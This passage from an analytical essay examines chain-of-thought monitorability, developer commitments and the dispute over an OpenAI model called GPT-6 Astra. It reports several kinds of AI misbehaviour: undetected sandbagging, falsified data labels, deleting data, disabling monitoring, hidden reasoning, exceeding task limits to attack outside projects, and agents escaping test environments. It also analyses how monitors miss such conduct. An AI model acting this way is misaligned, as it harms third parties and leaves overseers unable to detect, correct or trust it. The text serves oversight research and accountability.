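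The Frontier Model Forum recommends similar industry norms. All else equal, developers should avoid training reasoning to "look nice" and should prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, at least until other methods provide as much insight. For instance, they might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. Like Korbak and colleagues, the Forum does not rule out supervising the reasoning, even if this makes it somewhat less monitorable. It declines to recommend showing the reasoning to the public, because developers could feel pressure to clean it up. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on this.

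Both documents treat monitorability as one consideration among several. This is sensible in principle, but a developer under pressure to release a model can always find something that outweighs monitorability. Guideline panels reduce this problem by stating how certain the evidence is and how strongly they recommend a treatment, so readers can see which parts of a recommendation rest on judgement. A developer could do the same by publishing its estimates of *p* and *s*, their ranges, and the loss it would refuse to accept.

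### What developers have committed to

OpenAI has the most explicit public policy on reasoning text. According to Pachocki, it hid the chain of thought when it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it. Korbak, Carroll and Baker describe an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of frontier models. They also announced that OpenAI would report how well its models can control their reasoning, starting with the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

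The accidental grading that OpenAI disclosed in May did not change this policy. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would eventually reduce monitorability. Anthropic's errors show that such a rule needs checks. Anthropic had already found and fixed one exposure of reasoning in Claude Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research argues that it should have reworked its development process then. In its review of OpenAI's analysis, Redwood Research also calls for outsiders to judge whether a company has enough evidence for its claims about risk.

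OpenAI has since proposed broader requirements. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On November 30, OpenAI proposed shared safety checks for all leading developers. The first would test how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or what evidence would pass the check, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out.

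OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has the same gap. The company promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it doesn't say what the limit is. A medical trial with an undefined margin could never fail, and until OpenAI names a figure, outsiders can't tell whether a future model has exceeded the limit.

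### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The release of Astra started a public argument about these questions. On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique, called recurrent depth, is the looped design described earlier.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that OpenAI's use of recurrent depth in its Astra model, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes other critics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few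 red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the technique "potentially reckless". Several experts worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring and would share more about the architecture later. OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI also told Axios that it had not intended Astra to write out its reasoning less often (*AI models are becoming unknowable*).

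Pachocki and Greenblatt were on opposite sides of the argument, but both had co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that contained the disputed advice. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the European Union's code of practice turns the reporting recommended in that paper into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

The system card, published on September 3, confirmed a substantial loss of monitorability. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and often left out the evidence. Monitors that read everything also generally did worse, while those that read only actions did better. Part of that improvement is misleading, because in one test both models leaked confidential figures but Astra hid them more clumsily.

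Astra could also control its reasoning far more than Sol could. On the CoT-Control tasks, it followed the instruction about its reasoning in 60.9% of reasoning texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI was "fairly confident" that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning and "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain the difference. OpenAI linked the difference to Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing anything down.

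Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra is hard to monitor*, doubts that greater ability explains the whole drop, because it is larger than earlier trends would suggest and apparently nobody predicted it. Astra's control over its reasoning also increased during reinforcement learning, contrary to OpenAI's earlier finding. Mowshowitz notes that the losses were concentrated in tests where the model might have something to hide, and suggests that training data now contains many descriptions of developers reading models' reasoning. None of this identifies the cause, but the cause matters for the decision. OpenAI could reverse a change in architecture or data, but if the loss comes from ability alone, it would have to find other signals or slow down.

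### Whether OpenAI's evidence supports the release

OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model better aligned than Sol. It regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. Its largest comparison used 54,218 coding tasks taken from its own staff's work, with simulated tools. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, a gap that chance alone is unlikely to explain.

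But these are counts of alerts, and Astra is harder to monitor. Suppose every flag was correct and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious cases. Sol would then have had about 81 serious cases, 73 flagged and 8 undetected. Astra would have more undetected cases than Sol if the monitor caught less than about 81% of Astra's serious cases. Astra would have misbehaved as often as Sol only if the monitor caught 42% of them.

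A fall to 42% seems unlikely for this conduct, which includes deleting data without permission and disabling monitoring systems. These actions leave traces that a monitor can detect without reading the reasoning. In a separate test, OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, and a sensitive monitor that saw both the actions and the reasoning caught nearly every successful attempt. Serious misbehaviour has therefore probably become rarer in this kind of work. A fall below 81% is harder to rule out, so the number of unnoticed cases may not have fallen.

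Evidence from outside OpenAI points in the same direction but has its own weakness. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Researchers can check labels without reading the model's reasoning, so lower monitorability doesn't explain the difference. However, Astra often wrote that it was being tested, in 41.1% of samples at one setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

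The case for release is weakest for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test. A deliberate failure can look just like a genuine one, so a monitor needs the model's reasoning to tell them apart. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, Astra could do so undetected, even by monitors built to catch sandbagging. Here *s* may be close to zero, and the argument for safety depends almost entirely on the belief that Astra rarely tries to sandbag.

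OpenAI warned that it would soon have much less confidence in its monitoring if later models declined in the same way. Mowshowitz thinks its confidence should already be lower, because OpenAI uses Astra's reasoning as evidence that the model is aligned. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper and now works at OpenAI, answers that the monitors OpenAI uses in practice read actions as well as reasoning and still work reliably. Both are partly right, because the combined monitors appear to work well against visible sabotage, but conclusions about Astra's motives, or about whether it thought a test was real, deserve less trust than they did for Sol.

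### Evidence after an incident

After a failure, monitoring also helps people establish what happened. The count of undetected cases doesn't measure this benefit. Wildeford pointed out that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that developers must not sacrifice their ability to scrutinise their systems for greater capability. It cites incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

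Investigators can often establish from server logs what an agent did, but they also need to know whether it understood that the action was off limits. In simulated security exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects. It did so in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra's reasoning helped the testers tell whether it had overlooked a limit or noticed it and gone ahead, and showed that it had often considered the limits of the task before exceeding them.
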